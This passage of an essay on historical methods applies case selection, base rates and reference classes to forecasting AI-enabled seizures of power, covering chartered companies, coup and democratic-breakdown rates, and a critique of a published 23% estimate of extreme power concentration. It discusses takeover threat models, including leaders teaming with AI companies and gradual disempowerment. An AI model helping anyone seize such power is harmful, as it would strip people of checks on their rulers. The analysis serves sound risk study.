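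The principle can also lead researchers to exclude cases where a remedy worked. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, which made a military coup there nearly impossible. A researcher who dropped Costa Rica for that reason would miss one of the most effective protections against coups that any country has tried.

### Matched pairs

Someone with time for only two cases can choose a pair that are alike in most respects but differ in the suspected cause, then see whether the outcome differs too. Political scientists call this a most-similar design.

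The Virginia Company and the Massachusetts Bay Company make a good matched pair for studying what lets a company escape its government. Both received royal charters in the early seventeenth century to settle and govern part of North America. The Virginia Company's directors stayed in London, where a court annulled their charter in 1624. The Massachusetts company's leaders sailed to America in 1630 and took their charter with them. They refused to return it when the English government demanded it in 1634, and the Crown didn't manage to annul it until 1684. This suggests that it matters whether a government can reach a company's owners, which would be a reason to worry if an AI company's owners moved themselves and their data centres abroad. But the English Civil War, which began in 1642, also kept the government busy for years, and a matched pair can't separate the effect of the difference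 being studied from the effects of other differences between the cases.

It also matters who chooses the pair, and Seawright and Gerring (2008) show in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* how a formula can do it. To study whether wealth makes countries democratic, they predicted each country's wealth from the origin of its legal system and the latitude of its capital, a model they admit is oversimplified. They then paired countries with similar predictions but different actual incomes. The formula matched Costa Rica, with an income of $5,486 a head, with Benin, at $1,163. It also matched Singapore, at $27,020, with India, at $2,066.

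By the usual measures, Costa Rica was richer and more democratic than Benin, while Singapore was far richer than India but less democratic. The two pairs therefore support opposite conclusions about whether richer countries are more democratic. A writer who chose pairs by hand could have published either one alone and truthfully said that he had matched the countries.

A most-different design compares cases that differ in nearly everything except the suspected cause and the outcome. Medieval Egypt and fifteenth-century Milan had different religions, economies and forms of government, but both relied on outsiders to fight for them, and in both the soldiers took power. The explanation is therefore unlikely to be something peculiar to Islam or to Italian cities. According to Seawright and Gerring, analysts usually consider this design weaker than the most-similar design. In this example both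 cases have the same outcome, so we learn nothing about rulers whose hired soldiers stayed loyal.

### Letting chance choose

Researchers often say they chose a hard case, one where their theory seemed least likely to work. Fearon and Laitin (2013), in *Integrating Qualitative and Quantitative Methods*, distrust such claims. They knew of no published work in which an author called a case hard for a theory and then found that the theory didn't fit it.

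James Fearon and David Laitin propose choosing cases at random. In a statistical study, they had found that poor, populous and mountainous countries had more civil wars between 1945 and 1999, and they thought this was because weak states couldn't suppress small guerrilla bands. To check this explanation, they first stratified the countries, grouping them by region and by whether they had had a civil war, so that chance wouldn't leave out any group. They then randomly drew 25 countries and wrote a history of each.

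Algeria was one of the countries Fearon and Laitin studied. Both its civil wars began in years when their statistical model gave a raised risk, so a researcher looking for cases the model didn't explain would have skipped it. Its history let them check whether the model was right for the right reason. In 1962, just after independence, local guerrilla units feared that the new leaders would push them aside once the regular army arrived, and some fought while they still could. This was close to what Fearon and Laitin had supposed about new states. They were also surprised by how much they learned from countries that had never had a civil war.

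A researcher who chooses cases at random may get a country she doesn't know, and she will probably write a worse history of it. But she is also less likely to have drawn her theory from an unfamiliar country, which makes it a fairer test of the theory.

Seawright and Gerring object that random selection is unreliable when the sample is very small. They had a computer draw 500 random samples of 1,000 cases each from a population scored between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, and then 500 samples of five cases each. Both sets were right on average, but a single sample's average was typically off by about 0.009 with 1,000 cases and about 0.128 with five. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so with 25 cases it would be about 0.057.

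The two sides disagree less than it sounds, because Seawright and Gerring object to drawing a handful of cases without stratifying, while Fearon and Laitin drew 25 and did stratify. Most people who write about AI and history discuss three or four precedents, which is too few to rely on chance alone. They could still narrow the list by a stated rule and then draw lots among the remaining cases, as *Appendix F* does. Drawing lots can't correct bias in the list itself, since any case drawn from a book of famous conquests will be a famous conquest.

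### Do structured analogies predict anything?

A well-chosen analogy might still be a poor guide to the future. When US Environmental Protection Agency officials approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, the only comparison they used was the Welsh port of Milford Haven, which they considered the most comparable site. Critics said Milford Haven hadn't been operating long enough to prove it was safe. In 1996 a tanker ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

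Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a procedure meant to prevent this. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of a conflict and a list of possible outcomes. Experts name as many similar past cases as they can, rate the similarity of each from 0 to 10, and match each case's outcome to one on the list. The administrator then forecasts the outcome of the case that the expert rated most similar. An earlier version of the paper, Green and Armstrong's *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004), gives the results for each of the eight real conflicts:

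| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a telephone company | 25% | 0% | 8% |
| Artists occupy a gallery to demand state support | 17% | 10% | 27% |
| Athletes demand 55% of revenue | 25% | 18% | 57% |
| Employee disputes the downgrading of her job | 25% | 31% | 36% |
| Manufacturer considers building new plants | 33% | 36% | 38% |
| Appliance maker proposes a deal to a supermarket | 33% | 38% | 50% |
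| Two countries dispute water behind a dam | 33% | 50% | 92% |
| Nurses threaten more strikes over pay | 33% | 73% | 57% |
| Average | 28% | 32% | 46% |

The unaided column covers 106 forecasts, and the structured column covers 97. According to the researchers' statistical test, chance alone would produce an advantage this large about 4% of the time.

The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of analogies. Green and Armstrong didn't assign people to the two methods at random, and 44 of the 106 unaided forecasts came from experts who couldn't think of an analogy when asked. All the unaided forecasts in the telephone and dam disputes came from such experts, so the figures for those disputes compare experts who remembered something similar with experts who didn't. The dam dispute also shows the biggest gain in the study. Without those two disputes, the average advantage falls from 14 percentage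 points to 10. A fairer comparison counts everyone they asked for analogies, including those who found none. About 42% of those forecasts were right, against about 33% from people they never asked.

Forecasts were right 56% of the time when the expert named at least two past cases, but only 38% when the expert named one. The figure rose to 60% if the expert who named at least two also had direct experience of the closest case, though there were only 23 such forecasts. Long experience of managing conflicts didn't improve accuracy, and neither did discussing the problem with other people. Confidence didn't indicate accuracy either, at least for unaided experts. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes a companion study in which 28% of unaided experts' confident forecasts were right, compared with 41% of their unconfident ones.

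The fixed rule also did better than the experts' own predictions, which they made after listing their analogies. Of these predictions, 42% were right. In 22 cases, an expert's prediction contradicted his own analogies. Only a quarter of those predictions were right, while the rule would have been right in 45% of the same cases. This suggests that people arguing from history should decide in advance how to get from the cases to a conclusion.

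These were ordinary disputes that ended in one of a few ways, and experts could remember others like them. Nobody has direct experience of a company using AI to take over a state, so we can't use the 60% figure to judge forecasts of that. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, found that structured analogies were less accurate than having people act out the parties' roles (right 45% of the time, compared with 62%).

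### Writing the plan down first

Medical researchers register the main outcome of a trial before it starts, so that they can't later report whichever outcome looks best. The political scientist Alan Jacobs and others want qualitative researchers to do something similar by depositing a dated plan before they open an archive or start interviews. The plan would name the cases, the rival explanations, and the evidence that would count for or against each explanation. Jacobs accepts that this works only if scholars can credibly claim not to have seen the evidence, but he thinks they can in a good deal of research. Some supporters also want journals to accept or reject a study before anyone knows its results, which *Comparative Political Studies* tried in a special issue in 2016.

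Tasha Fairfield, a political scientist, and Andrew Charman, a physicist, think that explicit Bayesian reasoning protects against reasoning backward better than a plan fixed in advance does. In Bayesian reasoning, a scholar multiplies the odds between two explanations by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence. The result is the same whether the scholar thought of the explanation before or after seeing the evidence. Fairfield and Charman want scholars to state the rival explanations, judge how probable each important piece of evidence would be under each, and publish those judgements so that others can dispute them. An explanation tailored to fit the details should start with low odds. They also point out that good historians move back and forth between ideas and documents, and they worry that a fixed plan would discourage this.

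The calculation is right, but people have to supply the ratios. Suppose a scholar has five independent pieces of evidence, and each should count 2 to 1 in favour of her theory. Together they favour it by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. If knowing how the story ended leads her to give each piece 3 to 1 instead, the total becomes 243 to 1. Publishing the ratios lets a critic challenge them, which is an advantage over an ordinary narrative, but he can't challenge her omission of other cases unless she also explains how she searched.

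Registration is therefore better for choosing cases, and explicit ratios are better for weighing the evidence within each case. A scholar can do both. But a registered plan is of little use if its author has already spent twenty years reading about the cases, as people who write about Rome or the East India Company usually have.

### When everybody knows the ending

Green and Armstrong disguised past conflicts so that experts wouldn't know how they had ended. They asked the experts whether they recognised the conflicts and threw out eight responses from people who did. This method would work for an obscure company but not for the East India Company, because few other companies fit the description "a trading firm that conquered a large part of Asia".

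A partial remedy is to divide the work. One person writes the definition and draws the cases, and another judges them without knowing which theory the cases will test. The judge can record the conditions in each case before reading how it ended. Two judges are better than one, though a high rate of agreement can be misleading. If each randomly labels 10% of companies as escapes, they will still agree on about 82% of the companies, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

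Researchers can also set some cases aside for testing. The idea that small forces can take over centralised states but not scattered villages came from seventeen Spanish and Portuguese expeditions, so researchers can't also use those seventeen to test it. Someone could list Dutch, English and Russian expeditions, have a colleague record how centralised each opponent was, and only then look up who won.

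These methods don't remove hindsight from the definitions, because a person who knows enough history to define a population of cases usually knows which definition would help their side.

### A worked example: did chartered companies escape?

Someone studying whether companies with state-like powers escape their governments' control has a reason not to start with the East India Company, because it is the obvious precedent.

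The definition of the outcome should not refer to any particular company. For example, a company could count as having escaped its home government's control if it openly disobeys that government on war, territory or who governs, and the government tries and fails to stop it for at least ten years. The ten years are arbitrary, but the definition needs some minimum, because distant employees of every company ignored orders for a few months.

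The population could be every company with private investors that a European state, between 1600 and 1900, authorised both to govern land or settlements overseas and to keep armed men there. At least 28 companies fit, and a specialist could probably add more. The numbers follow the dates of their charters or other founding grants:

| Home state | Companies |
|---|---|
| England, Scotland and Britain | 1 East India (1600), 3 Virginia (1606), 4 Somers Isles (1615), 8 Massachusetts Bay (1629), 9 Providence Island (1630), 13 Hudson's Bay (1670), 15 Royal African (1672), 17 Company of Scotland (1695), 19 Sierra Leone (1791), 21 North Borneo (1881), 24 Royal Niger (1886), 25 Imperial British East Africa (1888), 26 British South Africa (1889) |
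| Netherlands | 2 East India (1602), 6 West India (1621) |
| Denmark | 5 East India (1616), 14 West India (1671) |
| France | 7 One Hundred Associates (1627), 11 East India (1664), 12 West India (1664) |
| Sweden | 10 Africa (1649) |
| Brandenburg and Germany | 16 African (1682), 22 East Africa (1885), 23 New Guinea (1885) |
| Austrian Netherlands | 18 Ostend (1722) |
| Russia | 20 Russian-American (1799) |
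| Portugal | 27 Mozambique (1891), 28 Niassa (1891) |

The next step is to decide which features to compare. Two that might help a company escape control from home are income from taxing the people it rules, which customers and investors can't withhold, and slow communication.

Eight companies are enough for an illustration. Four should come from the 17 chartered before 1700 and four from the 11 chartered later, so that they are spread over time. Anyone can repeat the draw if it uses a public string of digits, such as the decimals of pi. Read in pairs, these decimals begin 14, 15, 92, 65. If we skip repeats, numbers above 28, and companies from a group that is already full, we get companies 14, 15, 26, 28, 19, 10, 20 and 7.

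| Company | Main income | News from home | Boldest act of defiance | Escaped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Hundred Associates | Fur trade | Slow | None of note | No |
| Swedish Africa | Trade on the Gold Coast | Slow | None of note | No |
| Danish West India | Trade and plantations | Slow | A governor defied the company and the king in the 1680s | No |
| Royal African | Trade in enslaved people and gold | Slow | None of note | No |
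| Sierra Leone | Investors, then grants from Parliament | Slow | None of note | No |
| Russian-American | Furs | Slow | An employee tried to take over part of Hawaii in 1815–17 | No |
| British South Africa | Investors, taxes and fees | Fast | Its men invaded the Transvaal in 1895 | No |
| Niassa | Taxes and supplying labour | Fast | Portugal barely supervised it | Unclear |

None of the eight clearly escaped control. The Danes arrested their disobedient governor, Gabriel Milan, and executed him in 1689. After the raid on the Transvaal, the British government took control of the British South Africa Company's armed police. The Niassa Company is harder to classify. It ran northern Mozambique with little interference until its concession ended in 1929, but Portugal hardly tried to stop it, so it may have been neglected rather than defiant.

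If a quarter of the 28 companies had escaped, a draw like this would miss all of them only about 6% of the time, so escape was probably not common. But the draw can't rule out a few escapes, because if only two of the 17 early companies had escaped, it would miss both 57% of the time. With only 28 companies, a researcher should go on to judge them all. Fearon and Laitin note that two other scholars did this with all ten countries that had started wars while becoming more democratic.

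She would find that the Massachusetts Bay Company fits the definition best, since it kept its charter for fifty years after the government demanded it back. This was an odd escape because the company's members had become the colony's settlers and voters, so the result was closer to local self-government than to rule by a firm. None of the 28 still governs territory, so the count is zero if escape means permanent independence.

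The East India Company is what Seawright and Gerring call an extreme case, one far from the average of its population. None of the other 27 cases ruled as many people or had as large an army, so it is a poor guide to them. Whether it escaped depends on how strictly one reads the definition. The Company kept Warren Hastings in office after Parliament called for his recall in 1782, but he left India in 1785, less than ten years later. It also went on conquering territory for decades after Parliament forbade conquest in 1784, which counts as escape unless ministers' approval cancels Parliament's ban.

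The Niassa Company and the East India Company in Bengal both taxed people who had no say, and both are hard to classify. The six clearest failures in the table got most of their money from trade, investors or grants. This suggests that independent income matters more than slow communication, but because the idea came from these cases, it needs testing on others, such as the Dutch East India Company and the Mozambique Company.

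The boundaries of the population are disputable. They exclude the Congo, where King Leopold II of Belgium used a private association to found a state in 1885. He then ruled it until 1908 without answering to the Belgian parliament. That may be the most alarming episode of the period for this question, but it doesn't qualify because Belgium never granted him the powers. AI companies haven't received such powers either. The list is therefore better evidence about a company that a government decides to arm than about one that builds its own weapons in secret. The 28 cases also aren't independent, since governments learned from earlier companies and often wrote later charters with more supervision. Whoever compiles such a list knows roughly how most of the companies ended, so a second person should check both the definition and the labels.

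### A checklist for published analogies

1. Does the writer want the precedent to show that something is possible, how often it happens, how it comes about, or what prevents it?
2. How did the writer find the case, and which others did he consider and reject?
3. Can you define the kind of case it is without mentioning how it ended? If so, how many other cases fit the definition?
4. Does the writer discuss a case in which the same outcome was possible but didn't happen?
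5. Which likeness caused the outcome in the past, and which differences might break that link?
6. Would the lesson change if the story started or stopped ten years later?
7. What is the best precedent for the opposite conclusion, and does the writer have a reason for excluding it that he also applies to his own?

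## Turning past cases into probabilities

Estimating a probability from past cases requires choosing the right kind of case to count, as well as counting fairly. To estimate the chance that the United States will lose its checks on power in the next ten years, we could treat it as a country, a democracy, a rich democracy or a state with advanced AI. Countries have lost such checks fairly often, rich democracies hardly ever, and there is almost no record for states with advanced AI. Each group is a reference class, and the frequency of the outcome within it is a base rate. Because the United States belongs to all four classes, we can't tell from history alone which base rate to use.

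Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and many consider it fatal to the theory that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that rival theories also face it. Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief still has to explain why she assigns 2% and not 20%, and a theory that lets her assign any number gives her no guidance. Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. American democracy then has one probability of failing given that it is a democracy and another given that it is a rich democracy, and neither is the single true probability. He concedes that people still have to decide which one to act on. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) agrees that the hard part is working out which objective facts should constrain a person's belief.

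The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest reference class that still has reliable statistics. A narrower class resembles the target more closely but contains fewer cases, so the advice doesn't settle how narrow the class should be. An insurer can check its choice against thousands of later claims, and *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem of choosing a class for anyone who makes many predictions at once. They can't solve it for a single event, and there will be too few AI-enabled seizures of power to check the choice as an insurer does.

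### The outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was once in a group writing a school textbook, which they expected to finish in about two years. He asked a colleague how similar groups had done. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's group took eight years. Forecasters call an estimate based on similar past cases the outside view, and one based on the details of the case the inside view.

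The economist Robin Hanson defended the outside view of AI in 2008, arguing that people who reason from the details of a new situation are usually overconfident. His reference class was past jumps in economic growth. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he noted that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every thousand years or so under farming, and every 15 years after industrialisation. A third jump of similar size would shorten the doubling time to between a week and a month. An outside view needn't be conservative, then, but Hanson had only two jumps to go on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who debated him that year, replied that the method works when the new case comes from the same process as the old ones, and later complained that people used the phrase "outside view" to end arguments.

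By 2021 people were using "outside view" to mean much more than reference classes. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, lists over a dozen meanings, including trend extrapolation, deference to experts and suspicion of anything that sounds weird, and asks people to say which one they mean. Good evidence shows that forecasters do better when they start from base rates, but it doesn't show that weird-sounding claims are false. *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 forecast on the blog Astral Codex Ten, leaves some room for human-level AI arriving after 2045 because of "the Outside View argument", meaning that some smart people think it possible. That may be sensible, but it is deference and doesn't draw on past cases.

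Someone told Kokotajlo that people must rely on the outside view because nobody has seen an AI takeoff. *Taboo "Outside View"* calls this "exactly backwards", because base rates would be far more useful if there had been many takeoffs. One reader defended the term, saying that misuse is a poor reason to give it up and that remembering to take an outside view had often improved his predictions. Both can be right, because the usefulness of a base rate depends on the question. Many democracies have failed, so a base rate is a good starting point for asking whether one will fail. But there are no past cases to count when asking whether a few people will control the whole world's future.

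### How often democracies lose their checks

In *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010*, Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne (2011) counted 457 coup attempts. Of these, 227 (49.7%) succeeded, meaning that the plotters held power for at least a week. That percentage is the chance of success once somebody has tried, not the overall risk of a coup. It also leaves out self-coups, because the dataset includes only attempts to unseat the sitting leader.

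The Cline Center, a research institute at the University of Illinois, does include self-coups. One version of its list, covering 1945 to 2019, has 426 successful coups, 336 failed attempts and 181 conspiracies that never became attempts. The success rate is 56% without the conspiracies and 45% with them. The Center also classified the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021 as an attempted coup, a label that many of Donald Trump's supporters reject. If it belongs on the list, the well-known attempts in rich democracies include France in 1961, Spain in 1981, the United States in 2021 and South Korea in 2024, and all four failed. This is only moderate evidence that rich democracies resist coups better once one has begun, because four failures in a row would happen about 6% of the time even if half of such attempts succeeded. Rich democracies differ from other countries much more clearly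 in how rarely coups are attempted.

There were about 140 independent countries on average between 1950 and 2010, so 227 successful coups in those 61 years work out to a yearly risk of about 2.7% per country. The rate has since fallen to about 0.9% a year, based on today's number of countries and at least 11 successful coups from 2020 to 2025, ten in Africa and one in Myanmar.

If the yearly risk is p and doesn't change, the risk over ten years is

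1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

which turns 2.7% a year into 24%. Multiplying by ten would give 27%, because it counts a country that falls in the second year as still at risk in the third.

Coups are only one way to lose checks on power. V-Dem, a Sweden-based research project, also picks up gradual changes by having experts score every country's institutions. The Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) cites V-Dem's finding that the world had 88 democracies and 91 autocracies in 2024, and that almost 40% of people lived in countries becoming more autocratic. Neither number is a yearly risk. New democracies can offset losses in the total, and the population share includes people in countries that were already autocracies and gives more weight to populous countries.

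*How Democracies Prevail* (Boese et al., 2021) counts 36 democratic breakdowns between 1993 and 2019 in V-Dem's data. There were about 90 democracies in a typical year, so the average democracy had roughly a 1.5% chance of breaking down each year, or 14% over ten years. Only one in five democracies that began a serious decline avoided breakdown.

Income changes the answer most. *Modernization* (Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi, 1997) covers regimes between 1950 and 1990. Democracies with incomes below $1,000 a head, in 1985 prices, lasted about eight years on average, while those between $4,000 and $6,000 lasted about a century. No democracy fell while its income was above $6,055 (about $18,000 in today's money), Argentina's level in 1975, although 32 democracies spent a combined 736 years above it. Extending the data back to include the most famous breakdown of all, Germany in 1933,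 wouldn't add an exception, because Germany was then less than half as rich as Argentina in 1975.

Whether this record still stands depends on the definition of a breakdown. V-Dem moved Venezuela, Turkey, Serbia and Hungary out of the democratic category after 1990, and all four were above the Argentine line. Rich democracies have had roughly 1,500 country-years since 1990, so four breakdowns would be about 0.27% a year. But Przeworski defines a democracy as a system in which governments lose elections and leave. By that definition Hungary remained a democracy, because Orbán lost in 2026 and left office. Later events can therefore change the count, and Hungary could have been listed as a breakdown in 2020 and removed in 2026.

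*How Great Is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman 2023) uses more recent data and still finds that breakdown is very unlikely in rich, long-established democracies. Przeworski calculated that the United States had about a 1 in 1.8 million chance of breakdown per year, based on its income and how many times its parties had already handed over power.

| Reference class | Yearly risk | Ten-year risk |
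|---|---|---|
| All countries, successful coups, 1950–2010 | 2.7% | 24% |
| All countries, successful coups, 2020–25 | 0.9% | 9% |
| All democracies, breakdown by V-Dem's measure, 1993–2019 | 1.5% | 14% |
| Rich democracies, breakdown by V-Dem's measure, since 1990 | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| Rich democracies, Przeworski and Limongi, 1950–90 | None observed | None observed |
| The United States, Przeworski's model | 0.00006% | 0.0006% |

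The highest ten-year figure is more than 40,000 times the lowest nonzero one. For a rich democracy, the fourth row is the most defensible starting point. It uses the narrowest class that contains any events, and it includes gradual erosion, which is how such a country would most likely lose its checks on power. But the estimate is based on only four events, so removing Hungary would cut it by a quarter.

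### When the count is zero

Przeworski and Limongi counted 736 years without a breakdown, but the risk could still have been above zero. If the yearly risk had been 0.4%, there would have been about a 5% chance of seeing no breakdowns in 736 independent years, so the record is compatible with a ten-year risk of up to about 4%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials, here 736 years, gives a quick approximation of the yearly limit. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a single best guess by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Here the guess is 1 in 738, or 0.14% a year, and 1.3% over ten years. It depends partly on the imaginary cases, but it is a better estimate than zero.

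Very small numbers from a model need similar caution. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Przeworski's model doesn't apply to the United States today, and that the true risk would then be 0.27% a year. That possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in 37,000 a year, nearly 50 times the risk the model gives. Almost all the risk therefore comes from the chance that the model doesn't apply.

In *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, the economist Kaushik Basu applies to AI Bertrand Russell's story of chickens whose farmer treats them kindly every day until he wrings their necks. A longer record of kind treatment would not have helped the chickens, because all of it depended on the farmer's plans. Basu adds that people, unlike chickens, can change what happens to them.

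The 736 years also depended on shared conditions. Most of the rich democracies were American allies during the Cold War, and all of them needed human soldiers and officials. If one shared condition protected them all, their combined record is closer to 40 years of observing that condition. Zero failures in 40 years is compatible with a risk of up to 7% a year that the condition ends. AI could end the need for human soldiers in many of these countries at about the same time, and the 736 years provide no evidence of what would happen then.

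Cases that influence one another also carry less information when the outcome does occur. Officers in Burkina Faso and Niger had watched soldiers in Mali get away with a coup, so these weren't three separate experiments. Survey statisticians adjust for this with a formula for the effective number of cases:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of cases, m is the number in each related group and ρ is how strongly cases in a group resemble one another, from 0 to 1. If V-Dem's 36 breakdowns came in groups of six with a ρ of 0.5 (an invented value), they would be worth only about ten independent ones. The best estimate would remain 1.5% a year, but the plausible range around it would widen from about 1–2% to about 0.7–2.7%.

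### Adjusting for AI

All these rates come from a time when rulers needed many people's cooperation. Dean Ball thinks AI may end that need, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states have served human interests only because they needed human participation. They expect competition to push governments and firms to replace people with machines, without anyone plotting it. If they are right, past rates are too low. The honest way to account for this is to multiply the yearly rate by a stated number, give a range for that number, and explain both before calculating the result.

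Suppose, as an invented example, that one in five attempts to remove a rich democracy's checks succeeds today, and the other four fail because somebody refuses to go along. If AI replaced everyone who refused, every attempt would succeed, five times the current rate. Leaders who expected to succeed might also try twice as often, making the yearly risk ten times as high. Tenfold is a reasonable upper estimate for the next decade, because AI is unlikely to replace everyone who could refuse in that time.

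The low end of the multiplier's range should be below 1, because AI might reduce the risk. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes a hopeful future in which citizens use AI agents to check politicians' claims and compare them with the politicians' earlier statements, which today takes time and expertise. It also describes a bad future that resembles Orwell's *1984*. If the hopeful future came about, AI might halve the risk. A multiplier of 3, with a range from 0.5 to 10, covers both possibilities while treating an increase as more likely.

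| Starting rate per year | Ten-year risk, no adjustment | × 0.5 | × 3 | × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14% (rich democracies, Laplace's rule) | 1.3% | 0.7% | 4% | 13% |
| 0.27% (rich democracies, V-Dem's measure) | 2.6% | 1.3% | 8% | 24% |
| 1.5% (all democracies, V-Dem's measure) | 14% | 7% | 37% | 80% |

The second row implies that a rich democracy has about an 8% chance of losing its checks on power in ten years, with a defensible range of 1% to 24%. Most of that range comes from the multiplier. Historians can improve the starting rate, but only evidence about AI and the people who control it can narrow the multiplier's range.

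The table assumes that AI has its full effect from the start of the decade. If the risk were ten times as high only in the last four years, the middle row's 24% would fall to 12%. If recent data already include some effect of AI, the multiplier will count that effect twice.

A country that loses its checks on power may later regain them. Researchers working with V-Dem's data found that 52% of all declines towards autocracy since 1900 were later reversed, as were 73% of those in the last 30 years. Four in five declining democracies did break down, but many recovered afterwards. If 27% of breakdowns lasted, an 8% risk of losing checks would become about a 2% risk of a lasting loss. But AI might also make recovery harder, so the 27% needs its own multiplier, and "lasting" here means a few decades at most.

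### Forethought's 23%

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post of 26 November 2026 from Forethought's newsletter, the user nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century, and that someone solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

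The 23% assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved, so quoting it without those conditions overstates the risk. If superintelligence this century has a 70% chance, and alignment then has a 50% chance of being solved, the scenario contributes 0.7 × 0.5 × 23%, or about 8%. If those chances are 90% and 80%, it contributes about 17%, and if they are 40% and 30%, under 3%. None of these figures is the total risk of extreme concentration, because a small group might also take control with weaker or only partly reliable AI.

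The second condition also removes one deterrent, the fear that an AI might turn on its user. So the 23% is an estimate for a world in which AI systems reliably obey their owners and the danger comes from how the owners use them.

According to nonplus, the ranges are wide, and the numbers mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are "more fine-grained gut estimates". This description is frank, but breaking a guess into smaller guesses can make it look better founded than it is. If a route needs four steps and each has a 50% chance, the whole route has about a 6% chance. That rises to 13% if each step has a 60% chance, and to 24% if each has a 70% chance. Few people can tell whether they believe 60% or 70%, yet the difference nearly doubles the result.

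Dividing a risk into routes can also inflate the estimate. When the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students in 1994 what share of Americans died of natural causes, the average answer was 58%. Students who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately gave answers that added up to 73%. A long list of vivid routes to power could inflate an estimate in the same way, though a short list can leave out the route that happens.

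Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published the same month, objects to precise-looking numbers about AI catastrophe. Its authors claim no expertise in AI, but they have spent years criticising apocalyptic claims about the environment. They recommend examining the routes to disaster and the assumptions and arithmetic behind the numbers. This is good advice, but it counts against the claim in their title, since nonplus's post can be examined this way only because it gives a number for each route.

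One of the two largest routes is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI. No data exist on the final step, in which the autocracy's rulers come to control everyone's future, but the earlier steps have precedents. Researchers could list the important military and industrial technologies of the last two centuries and count how often a follower overtook the leader, and how fast. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, so this case would count as fast copying but not overtaking. Researchers could also study what leading countries did with their lead. As Basu notes, the only wartime use of atomic bombs came while one country had a monopoly. The United States didn't use its four-year monopoly to take control of the Soviet Union, although it might have done more with a weapon that could disarm a rival without a war.

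The other is a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. More than half of nonplus's 23% involves a head of government, and the evidence on elected leaders is the best available for any route. The Cline Center's list of self-coups and V-Dem's list of democratic breakdowns could help estimate how often such leaders try to remove the checks on their power and how often they succeed. But the lists don't record whether a leader had the help of a dominant firm, such as a broadcaster or an oil company. Someone would have to add that information and check whether leaders with such help did better. Even then, the estimate would cover only one country, and the leader would still have to prevail over the rest of the world.

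Routes that depend on the leader of an AI company add up to only about 8%. According to nonplus, this is mainly because the company's own government would probably notice the threat and could act against it. The 28 chartered companies that governed land overseas offer a rough check. None still governs any, which is consistent with a chance of up to 10% for each company, and so with the 8%. But this is weak evidence for the 8%, since those companies had charters and ruled far from home. It would be more useful to measure how long governments took to act against companies that grew too powerful in their own countries. American courts took some thirty years to break up Standard Oil's monopoly, while China stopped Ant Group's stock market listing within days of Jack Ma's speech. If governments typically take decades, and an AI company could become unstoppable in two or three years, 8% looks too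 low.

On every route, power must also end up with fewer than 25 people, and there are many past cases to draw on for this step. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz have catalogued 280 authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2010, and have studied how far the regimes' leaders took personal control of appointments and the security forces. Those records could show how often a ruling party or junta narrowed to a handful of people, how long that took, and how often the people being pushed out stopped it.
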